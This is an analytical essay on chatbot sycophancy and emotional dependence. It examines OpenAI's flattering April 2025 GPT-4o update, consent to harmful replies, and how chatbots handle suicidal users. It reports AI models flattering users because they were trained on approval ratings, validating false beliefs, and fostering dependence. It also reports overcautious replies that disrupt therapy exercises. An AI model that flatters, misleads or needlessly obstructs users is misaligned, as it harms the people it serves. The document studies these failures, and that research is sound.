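OpenAI builds an update from many separate changes, which it tests one at a time and then combines. In reinforcement learning, it scores the model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

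OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a general effect in a related setting. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

After training, OpenAI ran its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". OpenAI also tested replies on subjects such as suicide and health, but it used its tests for misbehaviour such as hallucination, when a model makes things up, mainly to track progress. This supports the view that the rules were written against an attacker. Even staff who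 were well aware of sycophancy worked with a release process in which most of the tests that could block a launch were for malicious use.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the leading versions to a small number of users to compare how they responded to each. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

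The managers had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. They launched it, and the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One of them jokingly pitched a café that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

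OpenAI's rule against sycophancy had been in the Model Spec since February. It may have had some effect in training, where OpenAI rewarded following the specification, among other things, until the new reward signal outweighed it. It had no effect on the decision to launch. The managers had good scores for general performance and users' approval, but only their colleagues' unease about sycophancy. A failed test would have been harder to set aside. But a test would not have been enough if OpenAI had only tracked the scores, as it mainly did for hallucination.

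OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of the warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If it reached the people who decided, they overruled a specific warning about behaviour that their own specification forbade.

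OpenAI deserves credit for publishing so much so quickly and for calling the launch "the wrong call". Its reasoning at the time was not foolish, since a company that let any tester's unease outweigh good data from users would release very little, and OpenAI expected the update to be subtle. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. That is probably true of ChatGPT, but staff had seen people use Replika this way in 2020, and OpenAI had written about emotional reliance eight months before the update.

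### Growth and competition

The *Times* investigation suggests a less forgiving explanation for the launch, that OpenAI wanted people to keep coming back. Early in 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, said this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about impressive research. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and HH did well on it.

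The pressure continued after the rollback. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5 had forgotten their rapport and the private language they had built with GPT-4o. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* adds that more and more AI companies seemed to be making their chatbots friendlier that autumn. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI cut short its testing of GPT-4o to get ahead of a competitor.

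OpenAI replies that it wants "healthy engagement" and that people return to a product because it is useful. This is a fair point, since people also return to a good dictionary. The company withdrew HH within days despite its popularity in the A/B test, and lost some goodwill by releasing a less validating model in August. A company that cared only about usage would have been slower to do either.

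Commercial pressure also explains the launch of HH better than it explains the missing test. Testing for sycophancy would have been far less trouble than the embarrassment, and a company chasing growth would want to know in advance that its new model would be ridiculed. Commercial pressure is a more convincing explanation for the failure to test for dependence. Flattery annoyed OpenAI's most vocal users within a weekend, while a lonely man who talks to ChatGPT every night complains to nobody and counts towards the daily target.

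### Whether a test was possible

Sycophancy was testable long before April 2025. Sharma and colleagues had published their code and data, and people at OpenAI were already working on an evaluation. But Sharma and colleagues' test might have missed HH. It measured how far an assistant's comments changed with the user's stated opinion, so a model that praised everything equally would have scored quite well. It would have been better to give the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and count how often each one recommended going ahead. One person could have done this in an afternoon, and judging by the cereal café, one message per plan would probably have been enough.

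*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most systematic sycophancy tests have used a single question and answer, and finds that models become more sycophantic over repeated rounds of feedback and reconsideration. A single-question test would therefore have understated HH's sycophancy, but it only had to show that HH was more sycophantic than the previous version.

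Dependence is much harder to test, but a developer can at least measure whether its model encourages attachment. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), which appeared two months before the April update, measured something close to this in GPT-4o and three competing systems. Relationship-building was the most frequent kind of human-like behaviour in all four, and each validated the user in more than half of its messages. OpenAI could have run a similar test on each update to check whether these behaviours had increased.

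Such a test would not have shown whether anyone was becoming dependent. OpenAI would have needed something like its month-long study with MIT to show that. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so running a month-long trial of each was hardly practical, and a month may be too short anyway. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable excuse for lacking a full test of dependence in April 2025. It has a weaker excuse for having no check on the model's replies, especially as the update changed memory, a feature that its own system card had linked to dependence.

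### What developers test now

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It took longer to add a dedicated test for emotional reliance. It released GPT-5 that August without one, although it claimed meaningful improvements over GPT-4o in that area and in reducing sycophancy.

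OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the tests on October 27, 2025, the same day as the Model Spec's rule on dependence. One test covers emotional reliance, and the other covers conversations in which the user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model and on the version released on October 3. Automated graders checked each reply against OpenAI's policies, and each score is the share of replies that complied.

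| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

In August, the model did worst on the two harms that OpenAI had not been testing. The gap is partly an artefact. OpenAI built both the new and the older tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the scores do not represent ordinary conversations, and the models had had longer to improve on the older tests. But in seven weeks, failures on emotional reliance fell from about half of replies to about one in forty. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have reduced the problem earlier, at least in the form that its tests measure.

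Outside tests found less dramatic improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT team found GPT-5 much improved in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team tested the model, praised its advice but said it could not detect harmful patterns in longer conversations. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

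OpenAI added the two new tests to its standard set for future releases, and its card for GPT-5.1 lists them as part of the safety review before deployment. The company has since applied similar tests to voice. On synthetic prompts designed to be difficult, its GPT-Live-1 voice model scored 0.91 on emotional reliance and 0.84 on mental health, compared with 0.72 and 0.57 for the older voice mode. In August 2026, with an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI published its first separate tests for users under 18. It ran that update's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use those settings.

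The most recent results are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). OpenAI reports that Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test, and beat it on all six tests for teenagers, which include emotional reliance and self-harm. It also reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm in which the danger is clear only from the whole exchange. OpenAI says it wants the model's behaviour to meet its "safety bar", but it presents these results as comparisons with earlier models and does not give the score at which it would hold a model back. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether failing these tests would block a release, a safeguard that was missing in April 2025.

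Independent researchers have begun to build longer tests. *CoMPASS* (2026) simulates users who become slightly more attached at each turn, to see whether the chatbot accepts each step. It tested eight models in conversations of up to 12 turns, with four kinds of user and five conversation paths, and used two other models to score the 800 transcripts. *EMPATH* (2026) has a model play people seeking help from emotional-support chatbots, in Mexican Spanish and American English. It checked its automated judge against a strict rubric and found inflated scores on 10 of its 19 metrics, a reason for caution about any score that one model gives another. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tests ten models for signs that they encourage dependence, such as professing love, disparaging the user's other relationships or encouraging a teenager to keep secrets from parents.

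A twelve-turn conversation is still short compared with two hundred evenings. OpenAI's work on longer periods relies on what it calls safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI describes recognising risks that become clear only over time as a "difficult, long-term challenge". The work covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI has named biology and cyber safety as areas for possible expansion. It did not mention emotional dependence, although few harms depend more on what happens over time.

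## Whether asking for a reply amounts to consent to its harm

Developers who left flattery and dependence out of their rules can argue that users asked for the replies that harmed them, but this defense works only if asking for a reply amounts to consenting to its harm.

Asking for something doesn't mean accepting everything that comes with it. A man who orders oysters accepts the small risk of raw shellfish, because most diners know about it, but he doesn't accept the effects of oysters that the kitchen left out in the sun.

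### What valid consent requires

The fullest accounts of consent come from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp hold that a patient autonomously authorises an operation only if she acts intentionally, understands what she is agreeing to, and is free of other people's control. In practice, doctors consider whether she has the capacity to decide, what she has been told, and whether she is free to refuse.

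Capacity is the ability to understand the relevant facts, weigh them and reach a decision. It applies to a particular decision at a particular time, so a feverish man may be able to choose his lunch but not to sell his house, and may be able to do both next week. Information covers the main risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. The doctor needn't pass on everything she knows, but she must not mislead. Freedom to refuse means that nobody has threatened or manipulated the patient into agreeing. Pressure from people who want his agreement invalidates his consent, but a lack of good alternatives does not, so a patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it.

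Consent also has a scope. Agreement to one operation doesn't cover another, and during a treatment that lasts for months, doctors ask again.

Much everyday consent is implied. A patient who rolls up her sleeve for a blood test consents by doing so, because she and the nurse both know what comes next. Typing a request to a chatbot can also imply consent, but only to the extent that the user knows what kind of reply to expect.

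### Praise for a business plan

The woman who asked about her friend's café easily meets two of the conditions. She is a capable adult, and she could close the chat or ask an accountant instead. The difficulty is that she lacked information. She asked for the chatbot's opinion of her plan, and when it praised the plan, she had no way of knowing whether the praise was deserved. If she knew the praise was automatic, she could discount it as she would praise from her mother. Flattery probably does most of its harm when people mistake it for a real opinion, which is also when their consent is weakest.

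*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether people can tell. It found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but on average the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

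They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum. One of the two varied the reply's tone, from machine-like to warm. In the other, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although AI had generated every reply. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got agreeable replies and people who got critical ones.

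| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower | 9% higher |
| Imagined quarrel, varying stated author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower | 15% higher |
| Own quarrel, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower | 9% higher |

Participants who got agreeable replies trusted the chatbot more and, in the live conversations, said they were 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

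The most important finding for consent is that participants often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper, they did so about as often as participants who had talked to the critical one. Flattery felt to them like an impartial view. People who saw their adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it without weakening its effect, so the usual disclosure that the user is talking to a machine doesn't supply the missing information, which is that the reply is flattering.

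In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the gap between the groups may come as much from harsh criticism as from flattery. They also tried neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side.

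These results are compatible if people already keep their original view after a neutral reply. Flattery would then do harm mainly by replacing an objection. This would still hurt the café investor, who needed someone to question her figures, but the harm would be harder to attribute to the praise itself.

Ibrahim and colleagues also produced the best evidence that people can consent to flattery. They had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels, and then choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely to say they chose it because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. Once they could compare the chatbots, many people seem to have known roughly what they were getting when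 they chose comfort.

An adult who has made that comparison and then asks for encouragement has a good claim to it. But most people don't make the comparison. Like Cheng's participants, they open one chatbot, with a default manner the developer chose for them.

A user would also have to know how often the problem arises, which varies in ways she couldn't guess. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. An automated classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Career and money questions were not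 among the exceptions, so the café investor would have been less likely to get a sycophantic reply than a woman asking about her husband.

These rates look much better than Cheng's, but the two teams measured different things. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly took a side, and they chose many of their cases because the user was at fault. Anthropic looked at whole conversations with its own models and had another Claude model judge them.

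Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back against Claude, and in 9% of the others. A user who objects to an answer may want to win the argument or to test the answer. If she is testing it, agreement defeats her purpose, but the model can't easily distinguish the two motives. Anthropic suggests that Claude gives way because it is trained to be helpful and empathetic, and because it gets only one side of the story.

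Publishing figures like these makes users' consent a little better informed, because people who read them know to be wary of a chatbot's advice about their marriage.

### Hours a day with a chatbot

The lonely man agrees to one conversation at a time. Each time he knows he'll get a friendly reply, and he wants one. Any harm comes from the conversations adding up, and he never agreed to that because nobody asked him to. Many participants interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues said they had drifted from work tasks to personal matters without noticing.

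A user can consent to the cumulative effect of a chatbot's replies only if someone can tell them what that effect is. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to find out in late 2024. In OpenAI's part of the research, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Jason Phang and colleagues surveyed users and used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

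The other part was a month-long randomised trial. Researchers assigned people to use ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day. In every group, people who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but somewhat less dependence than open-ended ones.

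The result about heavy use comes from a randomised trial, but it can't be read as causal because the researchers randomised only the voice and the type of conversation and let participants decide how long to talk. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and most participants used one for only a few minutes a day, so it provides little evidence about a man who spends his evenings talking to one.

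Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to showing cause, because they randomised how sycophantic the chatbot was. For three weeks, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or talked about personal matters every other day with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. People with the sycophantic chatbot didn't spend less time with other people, but they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this seemed to account for much of the drop in satisfaction.

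The effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it much. But this kind of harm complicates consent, because a man whose friends have begun to seem a little less understanding will probably blame his friends rather than the chatbot. In another of the team's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one then expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand, and felt more strongly that they had talked about the matter enough.

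Many people know the risks and use chatbots anyway. Vecchione and colleagues found that participants worried about dependence, one-sided validation and privacy, but kept using chatbots because other support was out of reach. One had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another couldn't afford $200, or even the reduced rate an online therapy company offered. Several said they didn't want to burden their friends. One wished she had a person to talk to and added, "I honestly don't wish [that] on anybody." Participants also described benefits, including a listener who didn't judge them and help putting their feelings into words.

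These users mostly meet the information condition for consent, so the question becomes whether they consent freely. Vecchione and colleagues call these users' situation a structurally unfair tradeoff, because people accept the risks for lack of a better option. That is a fair criticism of American health care, and OpenAI didn't create the shortage of therapists. But lacking a better option doesn't invalidate their consent, just as it doesn't invalidate the consent of a patient who needs an operation.

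The company is responsible for what its own product does to keep people there. Vecchione and colleagues list such features as validation by default, constant availability and the lack of any natural point at which to stop. If a chatbot met every attempt to leave with a reason to stay, its users' consent would be in doubt, as consent ordinarily is when the other party applies pressure. A product that is hard to leave only because it is pleasant, like a good pub, does not raise the same problem.

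A user who knows he depends on a chatbot doesn't necessarily consent to that dependence. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, and found people who recognised a compulsive habit and continued anyway. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, but this doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers had searched for words connected with flattery. Some of these people may have weighed the harm and decided to accept it. Others may have tried to stop and failed, in which case their continued use doesn't show consent. It would help to know whether a user has ever taken a week off, and how it went.

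There is also a danger of treating dependence as harmful in itself. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. They found behaviour associated with excessive emotional reliance in 63.2% of the conversations and observable harm to the person or their relationships in 10.5%. So most people who relied heavily on a companion at some point showed no visible harm from it. But the transcripts are weak evidence about long-term effects, because half of the people whose records had usable dates had a history spanning less than three hours.

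A sensible rule for the lonely man would have the chatbot ask for his consent again, as a doctor might during a long treatment. After some weeks, it could mention how much time he has been spending with it and ask whether that is what he wants. If he says yes and can stop when he chooses, his consent is about as good as most people's consent to their habits.

### A person in a suicidal crisis

When someone in despair asks for help to harm himself, the first doubt is whether he has the capacity to consent. Suicidal thoughts don't automatically remove that capacity, and many people who have them can still make decisions about work, money and treatment. But a crisis can narrow a person's attention until he sees no alternative, and it often includes a belief that nothing will improve. That belief may be badly wrong, in which case he is also misinformed about his future.

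Most suicidal crises pass. *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (2002), by David Owens, Judith Horrocks and Allan House, reviewed 90 studies of people who had come to medical attention for self-harm. After more than nine years, around 7% had died by suicide. This suggests that a request made in a crisis is poor evidence of a settled wish, though the figure doesn't measure how many people change their minds, because not all of these patients had meant to die.

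The same person can validly agree to other things despite his state. For example, he may want to talk for an hour without getting advice, and deciding that requires much less mental capacity than deciding to die.

These users are a small share of all users, but there are many of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found signs of severe vulnerability, such as acute crisis or danger, in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. Although their study is about protecting people's power to run their own lives, they write that for people in crisis, immediate safety should come before empowerment.

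### What a model learns from approval

Developers' case for deferring to users rests partly on ratings, since a company can take a thumbs-up as a sign that the user got what they wanted. A thumbs-up from someone in a crisis can't justify deferring to them. For everyone else, its value as evidence depends on whether the user already knew how things turned out when they gave the rating.

A programmer who asks for code can run it before rating the answer. His approval is good evidence that the answer served him, and a model that learns from it will write better code. Someone who asks whether her husband is manipulating her rates the answer before she has acted on it, so her rating records how the answer felt. If developers use these ratings as the reward in training, the model becomes more likely to produce whatever feels good at the moment of rating. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o was an extreme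 example of this. Whether such answers also serve her depends on how closely that feeling matches what she would think a month later, which the reward doesn't measure.

*Who's in Charge?*, from a team at Anthropic and two other institutions, contains the most direct evidence on real conversations. Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered when he holds false beliefs about his situation, makes value judgements that aren't really his own, or acts against his own values. They couldn't observe users' values in a transcript, so they looked for conversations that could cause one of these. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that government agents were following him, declare a partner "toxic" on one side's account, or write every message in a courtship and say how many hours to wait before sending each one.

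The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from none to severe. Its ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95% of the time. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude risked severely distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those on software.

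The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true within each subject area, so the difference wasn't merely due to people rating personal conversations more favorably than technical ones.

Approval fell well below average when there were signs that harm had actually occurred, meaning that users had made judgements or taken actions that weren't their own. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and come back to write that "it wasn't me". The evidence is partly circular, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly.

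By contrast, approval stayed above average among users who had come to believe something false, and most of them still held the belief. Their satisfaction is useless as a check because it results from the error.

The high ratings do not prove that users enjoy being harmed. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or unusually annoyed. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and users were not shown a more careful reply for comparison. The classifier also flagged potential harm, whether or not any harm occurred. Some of the women whom Claude told to leave an abusive partner were presumably right to leave, and had good reason to give a thumbs-up.

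Sharma and colleagues also checked whether this bias reaches preference models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select the best reply from increasingly large subsets. If the model rewarded disempowering replies, their share among the selected replies should have grown with the size of the subset, but it barely changed. This model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, had not picked up users' apparent preference for disempowering ones, but it did not select against them either.

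Ratings can mislead in some subjects and work well in others, so a developer need not give them up. It could rely on them for code, where the user can check the answer, and use another signal when the consequences come later. Anthropic used another signal for relationship advice. It created artificial conversations in which users pushed back in the ways that had most often made Claude give in, had Claude write two replies to each, and used a second copy of Claude to grade them against the company's constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships in a difficult test built from real conversations in which earlier models had flattered the user.

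Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to this training, since much else changed between the two models. The method also replaces the user's verdict with the company's idea of what is good for her, which brings back the worry about paternalism. If that idea is wrong, a grader that applies it won't detect the error. The user's later judgement would be a better signal, but developers would have to collect it.

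### What would settle it

A developer could test whether users' ratings match their later judgements. With their permission, it could take a sample of rated conversations about personal decisions and return to the same people after one month and again after six. It would show them their question with two unlabelled replies, the one they had received and a more critical one, and ask which they would now want. If people mostly stood by their original ratings, approval would be better evidence than critics allow, and the argument from consent would be much stronger. If they stood by their ratings on careers but not on marriages, the developer would know to stop using ratings for conversations about marriage.

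It is practical to follow up with people weeks after a chatbot advises them. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had people in Britain discuss their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, then contacted them again two to three weeks later. Three-quarters reported following its advice, yet their well-being was no better than that of a comparison group. Anthropic has called this kind of follow-up a promising way to study real outcomes, and it already has an interviewing tool that could do it.

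Researchers would need to word the questions carefully, because people can regret a choice to which they validly consented. The café investor, for example, may blame the chatbot even though she lost her customers to a new road. A better question is whether she would want it to answer the same way for a friend with the same plan, which separates the quality of the advice from her luck. Asking would not work for users who still believe what the chatbot confirmed, because they would endorse it again. For them, researchers would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as medical records or a relative's account.

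To study dependence, researchers need an experiment that changes how much people use a chatbot. The OpenAI and MIT trial let participants decide that for themselves. Hunt Allcott and fellow economists changed people's Facebook use in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) by paying users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users' reported well-being rose slightly, and they kept using Facebook less after the payments ended, which suggests that they had been using it somewhat more than they would have chosen. A similar study of heavy chatbot users could show whether lonely people become less lonely when they cut down, and whether they go back. It would have to exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot to get through suicidal thoughts, because losing it might endanger them.

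## Whether protective rules help the users they restrict

A rule that restricts a user for his own good can leave him worse off, even if he never validly consented to the harm it guards against. If developers had reason to expect that protective rules would do more harm than good, leaving them out was defensible.

The hardest case is a person who tells a chatbot that he is thinking about suicide. Hardly anyone argues that the chatbot should help him do it, but people disagree about how else it should respond. A developer can have it decline to discuss the subject and only give him the number of a crisis line, or have it keep talking with him while withholding anything that would help him hurt himself.

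### Refusing or staying

The clinical argument for refusing is that a chatbot knows little about the person and can be unpredictable. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 Americans who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health workers, then interviewed 16 of them. The clinicians generally wanted the model to refer people to a human. One cited the principle of doing no harm and said nobody can know how a distressed person will take what the model writes, so "the best thing is just to defer in that moment". Clinicians sometimes break a patient's trust too, for example by calling for help against his wishes, but they can try to repair the relationship afterwards, which she doubted a chatbot could do.

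The argument for staying in the conversation comes from the training that suicide prevention programmes give to laypeople. One widely used course, Question, Persuade, Refer, teaches them to ask directly whether someone is thinking of suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and connect them to it. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, a 2014 review of 13 studies by Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among the people asked, despite the common worry that asking will plant the idea.

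In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue by analogy with therapy. A therapist who suddenly ends treatment abandons her patient, which her profession's ethics forbid. Restricting him during a crisis isn't abandonment, because she explains what she is doing and stays with him. Ni and Yang propose that a chatbot should similarly acknowledge the person's feelings, explain its limits in plain language, offer at least two safe options and help the person plan the next step. They present this as a hypothesis and have no data on outcomes.

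Under crisis guidance, a helper should refer the person to care and stay with him while doing so. This gives little support to a chatbot that recites a hotline number and drops the subject. It gives little more to one that keeps him company without mentioning anyone else, because the helper's job is to connect him to care, not to become his main source of it.

Users will often decline a chatbot's referral to professional help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it, and that those with the most severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Care may also be hard to get. Vecchione and colleagues cite an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States. A rule that covers only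 the first referral therefore doesn't address how a chatbot should respond to users who decline help or are waiting for it.

### What chatbots do when the user declines help

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested this with 2,550 scripted conversations across 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and declined each time the chatbot recommended outside help. After declining ten times, or as soon as the chatbot stopped recommending help, he changed the subject to medieval history.

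In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply. When users declined, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after the first. The table shows how four of the chatbots replied to these refusals.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about the user's safety | Offered to keep talking | Asked what stood in the way of getting help |
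|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 1.6% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest to refusing, since it repeated the referral and did little else. Claude Opus 5.5 continued the conversation and asked about safety, but mostly stopped mentioning anyone else. GPT-5.6 Luna continued the conversation and kept referring the user to help, so a developer does not have to choose between the two. But almost none of the chatbots asked why the user didn't want help, which is the first thing someone with gatekeeper training would ask.

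The chatbots that stopped referring users elsewhere soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. When a user told Claude Opus 5 that he would rather keep talking to it, it replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and also asked about his safety. This response is kind and may keep him talking through a bad night, but it could also lead a person in crisis to depend on a chatbot.

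The refusal phase ended at the first reply without a referral, so Claude Opus 5.5's figures mostly describe one reply per conversation. In 76% of its conversations, the model recommended outside help again after the user had changed the subject.

The newer version gave up sooner in all five product lines where Nepal and colleagues could compare consecutive versions, and persistence fell by about half in OpenAI's two lines. They can't say why, and they don't claim that more persistence is better. They tested the models without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add.

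Evidence from real conversations is scarcer and more worrying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identifies 69 messages in which people expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The logs come from conversations that had gone badly wrong in other ways, so these rates probably don't apply to ordinary users.

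According to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), companion apps gave a crisis referral in 5.4% of trials in which the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots. Companion apps also offered only about 60% as much nonjudgmental listening as general chatbots did.

Pressure from the user also weakens other limits. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) examined 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager objected to an answer, failures to keep to limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than 80% of the chatbots, at least when the chatbots had no special instructions about teenagers.

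Caution can also harm users. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, gave four models exercises from prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient with post-traumatic stress deliberately revisits a memory so that it becomes less distressing. The models often interrupted the exercise to calm the patient, offered false reassurance or inserted inappropriate crisis resources. They acknowledged patients' feelings almost perfectly, but in the most severe cases three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. Three language models assigned the scores, and few people should attempt this therapy with a chatbot anyway. Still, the results show that a reply can satisfy a safety rule and be wrong for the patient.

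### Finding the people at risk

A chatbot can respond carefully only to people it recognises as being at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these rates to roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people in each of the two larger groups.

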